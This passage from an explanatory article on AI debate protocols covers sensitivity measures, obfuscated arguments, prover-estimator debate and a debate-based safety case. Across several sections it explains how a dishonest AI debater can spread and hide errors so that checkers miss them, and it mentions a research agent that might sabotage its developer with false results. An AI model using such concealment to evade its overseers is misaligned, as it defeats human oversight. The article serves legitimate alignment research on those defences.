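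Alice can fix this by changing the procedure. If 25 people vote on each clause and the majority decides, K falls from 1,000 to about 4. The procedure becomes 25 times longer, but the debaters do the extra work, since they only have to predict what people would say. So the value of K isn't fixed by the question. Someone who writes the combining rule with noise in mind can often make it much sturdier. Building in repeated votes doesn't help with a close majority, where opinion itself is nearly even. (K is related to the number that Li and colleagues use for the sensitivity of a conclusion to errors in a few of its parts.)

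### Everything in writing

The method requires Alice to write out the whole argument. The theorems cover procedures that a person could have checked by reading every step, given enough time. The judge doesn't have to read every step, but an honest Alice still works through all T steps and an honest Bob checks each one. At every step, both have to estimate what people would say. They do this using what they learned about human judgment in training, so the many simulated ratings take computing time but no human effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that debaters may not be able to predict human judgment this accurately.

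After training, no people take part in the debate. The two models still run it, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob stops her.

In one version, Alice also writes the procedure. The researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice supplies a plan, a justification for each part of it, and the results of carrying it out. The procedure includes checking that every step of the justification is clearly correct, so Bob can dispute how Alice proposes to combine the studies just as he would dispute a flawed study, by stopping the debate at the sentence that defends her method. For the nine drug trials, he could stop at her reason for using a majority vote instead of requiring every trial to pass, and raters would decide whether that reason is sound. This improves on having all sides agree on a rule beforehand, but it moves the difficulty to the raters. Most people can tell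 whether a study lost track of its patients, but far fewer can tell whether a particular statistical model suits the data, and if they guess, Alice only has to predict their guesses.

Some conclusions also have no written argument of reasonable length to support them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very capable AI systems may do computations that nobody could break into steps a person can check, and they leave open how an honest debater could defend those efficiently. An experienced reviewer who has read nine trials and thinks the drug probably works is in much the same position. She could state a probability for each trial, and raters could check any one of them, but if she can't write down how she got from the nine trials to her conclusion, Bob has no step to challenge. Prover-estimator debate, also from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is an attempt to do without the full written argument.

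## How far a conclusion depends on single pieces of evidence

Bob may suspect that Alice's conclusion about the nine drug trials is false without knowing which entry is wrong. He can then pick one of her six favourable trials at random. If her conclusion is false, at least two of those six entries are false, so he has at least a one in three chance of picking a false one. If she had claimed five favourable trials out of nine, one false entry could be enough to overturn her majority, and his chance could be as low as one in five. With 50 out of 99, it could be as low as one in 50.

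The numbers 3, 5 and 50 are values of what Li and colleagues call fractional block sensitivity, or sensitivity for short, written ρ (rho). The idea comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input a computer must read to answer a question about it. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits the definition to Tal and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan.

### Sensitive blocks and checking weights

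Alice lists n entries and calls each one true or false, and the combining rule turns them into a yes or a no. A *sensitive block* is a set of entries that would reverse the conclusion if they were all reversed at once. When six of nine trials pass, any two of the six form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves only four that pass.

Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. For each entry, the blocks that contain it may have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

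ρ = max Σ w_B, where for every entry i, the w_B of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

The six favourable trials form 15 pairs, and each trial belongs to five of them. Each pair can therefore have a weight of 1/5, for a total of 3. No choice of weights gives a larger total, because every sensitive block contains at least two of the six favourable trials, and the blocks containing any one trial can have a combined weight of at most 1.

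Suppose each entry i has a checking weight t_i, and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is also ρ, by the duality theorem of linear programming. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the earlier calculation of ρ as packing the blocks and this one as hitting them.

Bob checks one line of evidence, choosing entry i with probability t_i/ρ, where t_i is its checking weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the entries she got wrong form a sensitive block, since correcting them would change the answer. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob checks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

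The weights needn't be equal. Suppose a reviewer counts one large trial as 4 and six small ones as 1 each, and accepts the drug if the sound trials add up to more than 5. Alice says that all seven are sound, for a total of 10. Her conclusion is false if the large trial and any one small trial are unsound, or if any five small trials are. If the large trial has a checking weight of 0.8 and each small one 0.2, each of these blocks adds up to exactly 1, and all seven trials add up to 2. So Bob should check the large trial 40% of the time and each small one 10% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he finds a false entry at least half the time.

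Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, interpret the weights slightly differently. Their checker examines each entry independently, with a probability equal to its weight, and rejects the conclusion if it finds any discrepancy. It examines ρ entries on average and misses a false conclusion at most 37% of the time. So ρ is roughly the number of entries a checker has to examine if it doesn't know where the errors are.

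### How well errors can hide

ρ measures how well a dishonest Alice can hide a few errors that reverse the result. Dividing the block weights by ρ turns them into probabilities. If she uses these to choose which block to falsify, her conclusion is always false, but no entry is false more than 1/ρ of the time. At ρ = 50, every entry is right at least 98% of the time. At ρ = 3, her errors are much harder to hide, because at least one entry has to be false a third of the time.

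The same limit applies to honest mistakes. If each entry is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also arrived at fractional block sensitivity by studying prover-estimator debate, in which Bob states a probability for each of Alice's sub-claims. They needed to know how much Bob could distort the conclusion by slightly misstating every probability. They call a breakdown into sub-claims ρ-stable if shifting the probability of each sub-claim by up to ε shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. A breakdown is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated from the correct answers, is at most ρ.

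That equivalence appears in the corrected paper of July 2026. The main theorem in an earlier version had an error caused by the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error. The old definition limited the error in each sub-claim given the answers to the ones before it, while the new one limits only the overall error in each sub-claim.

Suppose 66 of 99 studies pass, and each may fail up to 5% of the time. Reversing the majority would take 17 failures among the 66. Under the old definition, each study has at most a 5% chance of failing whatever happened to the others, so the chance that 17 or more fail is about 1 in 50 million. Under the new definition, the failures can happen together. For example, a random 17 of the 66 could fail at once 19% of the time, with no failures the rest of the time. Each study would still fail only 5% of the time, but the conclusion would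 be wrong 19% of the time. Research teams that share a blind spot could make errors of this kind.

(The number K from doubly-efficient debate is the counterpart of ρ for answers that people give independently. It makes no allowance for errors that come together.)

### Votes, conjunctions and parity

| Combining rule | What Alice claims | Fewest errors that reverse it | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
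| Majority | All 99 pass | 50 | 2.0 |
| Majority | 66 of 99 pass | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | Two thirds of a million pass | 166,667 | 4.0 |
| Majority | 50 of 99 pass | 1 | 50 |
| All n must hold | Yes, all hold | 1 | n |
| All n must hold | No, some fail | Every entry she says fails | 1 |
| Odd number of true entries | Odd, or even | 1 | n |

For a majority vote, ρ is the number of entries on the winning side divided by the number that would have to change to alter the result. Li and colleagues use the example of two thirds of the studies being on the winning side, where ρ stays at about 4 however many studies there are.

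The two rows for "all must hold" differ so much because an error is harder to locate when Alice argues that every condition holds than when she argues that at least one fails. If she says that all thousand steps of a plan are harmless, a single false entry makes her wrong, and it could be any of the thousand. If she says that the plan is harmful because of step 412, Bob only needs to check that step. If she names three harmful steps in a plan that is in fact harmless, all three entries are false, and Bob can check any of them.

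A single piece of evidence may still be able to overturn the conclusion when ρ is low. In the debate about the holiday, the passport settles the question by itself. The sensitivity is 1 because everybody knows which claim to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability with a routine test in meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies. Researchers drop each study in turn and see whether the overall result changes. A conclusion can pass either test and fail the other. If 51 of 99 studies pass, dropping any one of them leaves a majority, but ρ is 25.5, because two errors among the 51 would overturn the majority and Bob has little chance of finding either. The passport fails the dropping test but has the lowest possible sensitivity.

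### Many lines and narrow margins

Weighing evidence usually means adding up weights and comparing the total with a threshold θ. Suppose entry i contributes aᵢ if it is true and nothing if it is false, and the conclusion holds when the total is above θ. The margin m is the total minus θ.

1. Reversing entry i moves the total by |aᵢ|, the size of its weight without the sign.
2. A set of entries can reverse the conclusion only if it moves the total by at least m, so the sizes in every sensitive block add up to at least m.
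3. Give entry i the checking weight |aᵢ|/m. The weights in every sensitive block then add up to at least 1, as they have to.
4. The sensitivity is the smallest total that any such set of weights can have, so it can't be more than the total of these:

ρ ≤ (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|) / m.

The bound is the total absolute weight divided by the margin. Only entries whose reversal would move the total towards the threshold need a checking weight, and leaving out the others often makes the bound tighter. For a two-thirds majority, the bound is 6 if the total includes every vote and 4 if it includes only the winning votes.

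The earlier drug has one large trial in its favour, weighing 2, and twelve small trials against it, weighing 0.5 each. The total is −4 and the absolute weights add up to 8, so the conclusion that the drug doesn't work has a sensitivity of at most 2. The exact value is 1.5, because at least eight of the twelve small trials would have to be unsound for that conclusion to fail.

Sensitivity depends on how close the vote is, not on the number of lines of evidence in itself. A 60–40 vote has a sensitivity of 6 whether there are a hundred votes or a million. At 51–49 the sensitivity is 51, and at 50.1–49.9 it is 501. More evidence of the same kind increases the total and the margin in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

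The bound depends on how strong the typical line of evidence is. When the lines are independent, their weights vary as much as Turing's result predicts, and the odds start out even, the bound is about 2.5 if each line favours the truth by an expected 1 deciban. If each favours it by an expected 0.01 decibans, the weights on the two sides nearly cancel and the bound rises to about 24. Once there are enough lines for the total weight to be close to its expected value, adding more changes neither figure.

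Sensitivity also depends on how Alice words her claim. If 66 of the 99 studies pass, "more than half pass" has a sensitivity of 3.9, while "exactly 66 pass" has a sensitivity of 99, since any one error makes it false. The halving procedure for sums defends exact totals, so it is about as fragile as an argument can be. Bob can still cope in that procedure because he knows which half is false.

A low sensitivity doesn't help against exaggerations too small for the judge to notice. Bob finds a false entry on his first try, but the judge can't tell that it is false.

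### Should a fragile argument lose?

Li and colleagues let Bob win immediately if he can show that the sensitivity of Alice's breakdown exceeds an agreed limit, whether or not her conclusion is true. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step and could fail because of one or two of those judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree, and add that their own method can't distinguish true claims with unstable arguments from false claims, so it rejects both. In their proof, this makes the method less useful but not less safe. An honest Bob can still beat a false claim, and an honest Alice needs only one stable breakdown, even if all others are unstable.

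The limit ρε shows how much doubt a high sensitivity justifies. If judges get each entry wrong 5% of the time, a two-thirds majority is wrong at most 20% of the time, but the limit gives no guarantee for a majority of 50 out of 99. If they get each entry wrong once in 10,000 times, even the majority of 50 out of 99 is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. So a high sensitivity is a good reason for doubt when the judgments are uncertain, but not when they are nearly certain.

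Two common kinds of fragile claim can still be trusted for this reason. A proof with 10,000 steps fails if any step is wrong, but a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof with practically no errors. An election that one side wins by 500 votes out of six million has a sensitivity of about 12,000, but officials recount every ballot, and people don't assume the result is wrong just because it is close.

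An honest Alice with a close vote has no good option under the rule of Li and colleagues. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support her. If she reports 50, she loses. If she claims 66 to make her case look more robust, 16 of those 66 entries are false, and checking one at random exposes a false entry about a quarter of the time.

Barnes raised the broader objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the method. She wrote that the definition of stability at the time ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such an argument but still assigns it a high number, n. Barnes also doubted that there is a short and stable argument for everything AI systems know. Her counterexample, which she credits to Paul Christiano, is unsupervised translation, where a model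 learns to translate without being shown any translations. The model may well know that a sentence is right without having a list of reasons.

She conceded that such cases might be rare. The honest people in her own experiments may have lost because they used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have made more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that the argument must be stable, it must be short, and Alice must know the answers to her own sub-claims, all at once. The last condition matters because mathematicians can rewrite any problem so that there is plenty of independent evidence for the answer, but Alice may be unable to work out the claims that make up that evidence.

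Barnes's other suggestion matters more for weighing evidence. She hoped for rules that could separate arguments where the debaters would quickly see which part was wrong, if any part were, from arguments where they wouldn't. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish the two because it describes the case where Bob knows nothing about where the errors are, whereas an expert who can reject a false lemma at a glance doesn't need a wide margin.

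That leaves claims like "no step of this plan is harmful". These claims are often the most important, they rest on fuzzy judgments, and their sensitivity equals the number of steps.

### Asking more people

Redundancy can make a conclusion depend less on single pieces of evidence. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a single AI system that has to convince a human without an opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers it uses are wrong. The system first commits to all the answers, so that it can't change them later, and the human then checks about 2/ε of them at random. If the result is false, more than a share ε of the answers must be wrong, and the checks have at most a 14% chance of missing all of them. For a two-thirds majority, ε is about 1/6, so about 12 checks are enough.

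Li and colleagues point out that an ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. Chen and colleagues, citing *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024), need robustness because a human facing a single system has to check every answer if the result depends on every answer being right. No protocol can avoid this.

Chen and colleagues suggest that many natural tasks could be made robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they list this as an open question.

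In the contract with 1,000 clauses, asking 25 people about each clause cut K from 1,000 to about 4, so it handles raters' random mistakes very well. It does not improve ρ, because all 1,000 majorities must still be yes, and 13 wrong answers about one clause are enough to reverse its majority. Each clause now contributes 25/13 to the sensitivity, raising the total from 1,000 to about 1,923. With any odd number of raters per clause, the total for n clauses lies between n and 2n. There are now 25,000 answers to check instead of 1,000, and the wrong ones can all be about the same clause.

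Repeatedly splitting the contract into halves doesn't reduce the total sensitivity either. The claim "both halves are fine" has a sensitivity of 2, but sensitivities multiply across levels, so ten levels of halving give 1,024 again.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving used majority voting to argue that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgment. Majority voting works under the old definition because each answer is unlikely to be wrong whatever came before it, so a majority will almost never be wrong. Under the corrected definition, 13 of 25 answers can be wrong together, so majority voting leaves the conjunction as fragile as before.

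Redundancy lowers ρ when each extra piece of evidence bears on the whole conclusion. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of the large software change, Alice supplies many tests of what the program does instead of defending every line. Together, the tests make it likely that the code works, even if Bob doubts each one. If the conclusion requires most tests to hold up, it is as sensitive to each test as a majority vote is to each vote.

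But the claim is now that no line of the program is harmful. A program with one harmful line can still pass most of its tests if that line runs only on a particular date. The tests are good evidence against faults that would show up in many places, but weak evidence against one that somebody has hidden. To establish the claim, either the judge has to check every line or Bob has to know where to look.

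## Debate rules for opponents who cannot find the false claim

Bob may be certain that a program contains a harmful line, because he has watched the program misbehave, and still have no idea which line it is. In a debate that follows a single path, he has to dispute one part of Alice's argument, and he loses if he picks a harmless line. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution. Researchers have since proposed two sets of rules under which Bob doesn't need to find the flaw, but both work only if Alice's argument has low sensitivity.

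### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the standard example, a computer shows that a whole number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself, without finding such a divisor. By a theorem of Fermat's, if an odd number n is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. But 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 must be composite, and the calculation never uses its divisors, 3 and 5. Tests of this kind are quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but finding the divisors is so much harder that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty.

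Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a composite number, is prime. A composite number always has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, so she splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could reliably tell at every split, he could find the divisor himself. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,024 rounds of halving, and if Bob guesses each time, he reaches the divisor in about one debate in 10³⁰⁸. Otherwise, the judge examines a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, and Alice wins. She doesn't need to know the divisor either, so her strategy takes almost no computation.

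Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number is easy but finding its divisors is hard, so his failure to produce a divisor means little. They were worried about arguments for which Bob has no such explanation.

Barnes and Christiano encountered arguments with flaws that opponents couldn't find when they ran debates between people about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. By then, the researchers had changed the rules to stop simpler tricks. Debaters had to state their claims explicitly, which made it harder to dodge questions. If a statement was ambiguous, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point had to explain it, so the debater couldn't choose its meaning later. The dishonest side could still win by using an argument with a flaw the opponent couldn't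 find, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics problem they had studied.

To defend a false answer F, Alice picks a related statement A that both debaters think is about 50% likely to be true. She claims A, and she also claims that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. It's the first if A is false, since in logic "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false, and the second if A is true, since F is false. She then defends each claim the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and Bob has no more reason to suspect that one than any other.

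Honest arguments about the same problems looked much like this. One such argument already had around 30 claims when it was less than half written out, and many of those claims could have undermined the conclusion if wrong. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%), and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

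The judge hears the same thing whether Alice's long argument is honest or obfuscated. Alice says that it is sound, and Bob says that it has a flaw somewhere but he can't say where. Every claim the judge checks in the honest argument is true, and so is almost every claim in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if someone who picked branches at random would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were false. This holds if the argument is short, or if its conclusion is false only when many of its claims are false.

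Alice could instead write out her whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate. But a version that people can check may be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own calculation is short, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024).

### Making Alice find the error

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues moved the burden of finding an error from Bob, the estimator, to Alice, the prover. Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to find a probability that he got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

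1. Alice answers the question. Bob states a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob states how likely every possible combination of true and false parts is.
4. The judge draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the combining rule. The result counts as 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
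5. If Alice said "too low", she gains the result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she gains the opposite amount. Bob loses whatever she gains.
6. Alice picks one part, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part and Bob's probability for it.
7. On the final claim, the judge's own verdict replaces the random draw. A separate copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, supplies the evidence for it, so she can't tailor the evidence to the dispute.

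Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. This reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ρ is the highest sensitivity the rules allow for and d is the number of levels in the debate. The stakes then grow by a factor of ρ each round, up to 1 for the final claim.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime, and that three levels of splitting into ten ranges are enough for the judge to check the last range. Bob says there is no chance that the number is prime, so she gets nothing at the start. He says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a divisor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing in that round either. Whichever range she picks, he has given it a 10% chance of containing the divisor, and he divides that chance evenly among its ten parts. After the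 third split, he is 99.9% sure that the last range has no divisor. If Alice says that this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages out to zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about where the divisor is.

Now suppose six of the nine drug trials pass, and she truthfully claims that most do. The sensitivity is 3, and one level of splitting is enough. The stakes are 1/9 at the start, 1/3 when Bob rates the trials, and 1 when the judge examines one. Bob could lie and say her claim is only 20% likely.

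| Bob's strategy | Start | Rating the trials | Judge's verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Says 20%, then rates every trial truthfully | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Says 20% and rates the trials to match | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |

If Bob rates the trials truthfully, his ratings contradict the 20%, and Alice collects a third of the difference. To stay consistent, he has to say that at least two of the six good trials fail 80% of the time. His rating for one of them is then at least 27 points too low, and Alice picks that one. Bob therefore does best by telling the truth at the start.

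This depends on the low sensitivity. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. These claims are consistent, and his estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points for any step Alice chooses. He would say the same about an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future rules might treat such claims separately, for instance by requiring a machine-checkable proof of every mathematical claim and keeping this kind of debate for fuzzier claims.

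### What the theorem guarantees

The July 2026 version of the theorem, which replaced the flawed one of 2025, has two parts:

- *Completeness.* Suppose Alice can answer every part correctly on all but a share γ of questions, and the sensitivity of her breakdowns stays at or below ρ on all but a share γ. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
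- *Soundness.* For any strategy Alice follows, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η. The smaller η is, the more computing power Bob needs.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on average, and an Alice who always lies earns at most η. So η must be well below 1/256 for training to favour honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice will answer almost every question correctly if η is small enough, she can nearly always give a stable argument made of claims she can answer, and neither side can do much better by changing its strategy.

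The soundness part holds even if Alice's argument is as fragile and obfuscated as possible. To prove it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who thinks every combination of answers is equally likely. They look for a way Alice could exploit his probabilities, adjust them to prevent this, and repeat. They prove that a limited number of adjustments is enough. But each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure in practice. The argument proves that a good Bob of moderate size exists, and training would have to find him by other means.

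That strategy for Bob is also a response to one particular strategy for Alice. If she changes hers, he may need to change his, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so a false claim can still earn Alice more than a true one on a single question.

### Why Bob needs short lists

Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false parts, where q is the number of parts. The theorem's bound on his size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q). The exponential factor is 64 for two parts, about 134 million for nine and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is a small fixed number.

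Alice has to arrange a long list of evidence in layers, which makes her argument more sensitive. Suppose 54 of 81 studies support a drug, and she claims a majority. If she listed them all at once, the sensitivity would be 54/14, or just under 4, but the exponential factor in Bob's computation would be about 10⁷³. She can instead sort the studies into nine groups of nine, each with six supportive studies, and claim that every group has at least six. Seven such groups would guarantee 42 supportive studies, which is a majority of 81. The sensitivity of the upper layer is 3, because three of her nine claims would have to be false to leave fewer than seven. Within a group it is 6, because the group's claim fails if any one of the six studies does not support the drug.

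The exponential factor is now 134 million per layer, but the combined sensitivity has risen from under 4 to 18. The rules use the same limit for every layer, so that limit must be at least 6, which lowers an honest Alice's guaranteed reward from 1/16 to 1/216. There may be better ways to group the studies, but any grouping into yes-or-no claims loses some of the margin.

### Choosing a part at random

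Li and colleagues designed simpler rules that avoid this cost. Bob states no probabilities and doesn't need to know whether any part of Alice's argument is true:

1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into parts and says whether each part is true. The combining rule must turn these answers into the claim she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the breakdown. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
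3. Otherwise he picks one part at random, using the checking weights from that calculation as relative probabilities.
4. Alice defends her answer for that part in the same way, until the judge decides a final claim.

An honest Alice always wins if she knows the right answers and a breakdown that stays within the limit. If her claim is false, the checking weights give Bob at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an answer she got wrong, as they did when he checked a single line of evidence.

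In that case Alice has to defend a false answer, and Bob has at least the same chance again at the next level, whatever happened before. After d levels, the chance that the final claim is false is at least 1/ρᵈ. (If she breaks a rule on the way, she loses sooner.)

Suppose Alice's claim rests on 99 studies, each study on 99 measurements, and each measurement on 99 readings. At each level, a majority of the 99 items must hold, and Alice claims that two thirds do. The sensitivity is then just under 4 at every level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. The chance that 191 runs all miss it is at most (63/64)¹⁹¹, a little under 5%.

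| Method | Final claims examined |
|---|---|
| Check every reading | 970,299 |
| 191 runs of random choice | 191 |
| Minimum for any method that is right 95% of the time | 58 |

Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment here, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 readings. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Alice answers 99 parts at each of three levels, for a total of 297 parts per run.

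Their guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, because Bob doesn't have to keep adapting to Alice.

The minimum in the table comes from their second result, which treats human judgment as a black box. The checker can ask a person a question and hear the answer but can't see how the person reached it. The minimum applies even to a checker that sees the complete tree of claims, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers.

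Even so, if the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, a checker's chance of accepting a true claim can exceed its chance of accepting a false one by at most m/ρᵈ, where m is the number of questions it asks. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the checker needs a gap of 0.9, which takes at least 0.9 × 64 = 57.6 questions when ρᵈ = 64.

The proof uses the weights a dishonest Alice would use to hide her errors. For any way of choosing m questions, there is a set of final claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were all false, and the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If exactly those claims are false, a checker that misses them all sees what it would see if Alice were right.

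The minimum includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what people would say, so a better-trained Bob can't avoid it just by doing so. But it applies to one particular tree, and Alice may know a less sensitive way to break down the same question. Like sensitivity, it also doesn't account for anything Bob may have learned about where errors tend to occur.

### An honest Alice who makes mistakes

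The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she answers every part correctly at every level and that the judge is always right about the final claim. Neither assumption is realistic for fuzzy judgments, which are the reason for limiting sensitivity.

Suppose that 5% of the final claims an honest Alice defends are wrong. If losing a single run is enough to reject her conclusion, her chance of surviving 191 runs is 0.95¹⁹¹, or about 1 in 18,000. To survive 95% of the time, she could be wrong about at most 1 final claim in 3,700. A judge who misreads 5% of the final claims would have the same effect.

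The natural remedy is to compare how often Alice loses with how often a liar would lose. A liar who hides her errors as well as possible, and is right about everything else, loses 1 run in 64, or 1.6%. The comparison works only if an honest Alice loses less often than that. If her error rate is 5%, she looks worse than the liar. If it is 0.5%, about a thousand runs are enough to tell the two apart, with roughly a 5% chance of a mistake either way. Errors at the upper levels count too, so with a 5% error rate at all three levels, she would lose about 14% of her runs.

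An honest Alice can have more false readings than a liar, because the liar puts hers where they matter. If Alice claims two thirds at every level, 287,496 readings support her through favourable measurements and studies. A liar can overturn the conclusion with false readings in 17 studies, in 17 measurements in each study and in 17 readings in each measurement. That makes 4,913 false readings, or 1.7% of the 287,496. An honest Alice who is wrong about a random 5% has more than 14,000 false readings, but her conclusion is still right because 17 of them almost never fall in the same measurement. The judge sees only one reading per run and so can't tell scattered errors from concentrated ones.

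The judge's errors are easier to deal with if they are random, because they affect honest and dishonest debaters alike. If the judge misreads 5% of final claims, an honest Alice who makes no mistakes of her own loses 5% of her runs, while a liar loses 6.4%. Telling them apart takes about 3,000 runs and a very accurate estimate of the judge's error rate.

The more levels Alice splits a claim into, the more accurate she has to be. With ρ = 4, each extra level divides the liar's rate of losing by four, so at five levels an honest Alice would have to lose fewer than 1 run in 1,024. The 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ reward in prover-estimator debate shrinks in the same way, and the theorem for that protocol also assumes that she can answer every part.

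### Doing without Bob

Both sets of rules assume that the debaters are well matched, which Chen and colleagues doubt. They point out that debate needs two AI models with the same abilities, both properly motivated to argue, one of which is truthful. The last requirement worries them most, because it depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

An alternative to debate is a single AI system that commits to all its answers, proves cryptographically that its result follows from them, and lets a person check a random sample. In the example with 99 parts and three levels, false answers to 4,913 of the 970,299 final claims, or about 0.5%, could overturn the result. About 600 random checks would catch at least one of them 95% of the time. This is only about three times as many checks as in the debate, but the system first has to produce all 970,299 answers. The whole computation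 must also be specified in advance, whereas debaters can choose how to break down their claims as they go.

Computer scientists have long known that one powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can settle. This theorem, IP = PSPACE, places no limit on sensitivity, and its proof relies on algebra. Suppose one score in a list of eight is false. A checker who looks up one score at random finds the error one time in eight. Now suppose the prover fits a polynomial of degree at most 7 through the eight scores, using arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009, which gives the checker 1,009 positions to choose from. Two different polynomials of this kind agree in at most seven positions, so one false score changes the value almost everywhere. A checker who compares the polynomials for the false and correct lists at one random position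 finds a difference more than 99% of the time.

To do this, the checker has to know the correct value at a position such as 503, where there is no score. If a program produced the scores, the checker can work towards that value from the program's formulas, but human judgment provides no such formulas. If a reviewer scored a list of eight studies, there is no 503rd study for her to judge. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could work for human judgment, since one would essentially have to read the code that a person's judgment runs on.

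A proof method *relativises* if it still works when everyone involved can consult a black box. The 2018 debate theorem relativises but IP = PSPACE doesn't, so adding an opponent makes up for not being able to look inside human judgment. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

Chen and colleagues have a version that uses algebra. It needs only one question if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial and the checker can ask for the polynomial's value at any position. This could work for a database, because its entries can be extended to a polynomial in the same way as the eight scores. Chen and colleagues see this version as a step towards black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn. A developer has the code of a model trained to imitate human judges, but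 a proof about that model's verdicts would be only as good as the imitation.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through prover-estimator debate.

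Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a process too large to run, in which the debaters explore every branch and simulated judges decide every final claim. Training can only approximate this process, so the developer has to show that it meets a stability condition, meaning that small changes in its inputs wouldn't change its answers on most tasks. They didn't yet know what evidence could support this condition and left its box in their diagram blank.

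They don't consider stability strictly necessary for safety, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is unstable. But the method is of little use if that happens with many of the questions the company cares about. They suggested relaxing the condition by either rewarding honesty instead of correctness or turning an unstable process into a stable one. The second approach looks harder, because Li and colleagues showed that better debate rules alone can't achieve it as long as human judgment stays a black box, so Alice would have to find a different argument.

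One question in the sketch shows how difficult this could be. Before the company uses a research paper that the agent has written, a version of the model debates questions such as whether the paper contains any untrue claims. If the paper makes 300 claims and Alice defends the answer "none are untrue" claim by claim, that answer has a sensitivity of 300. With a limit of 4, she would lose even if every claim were true.

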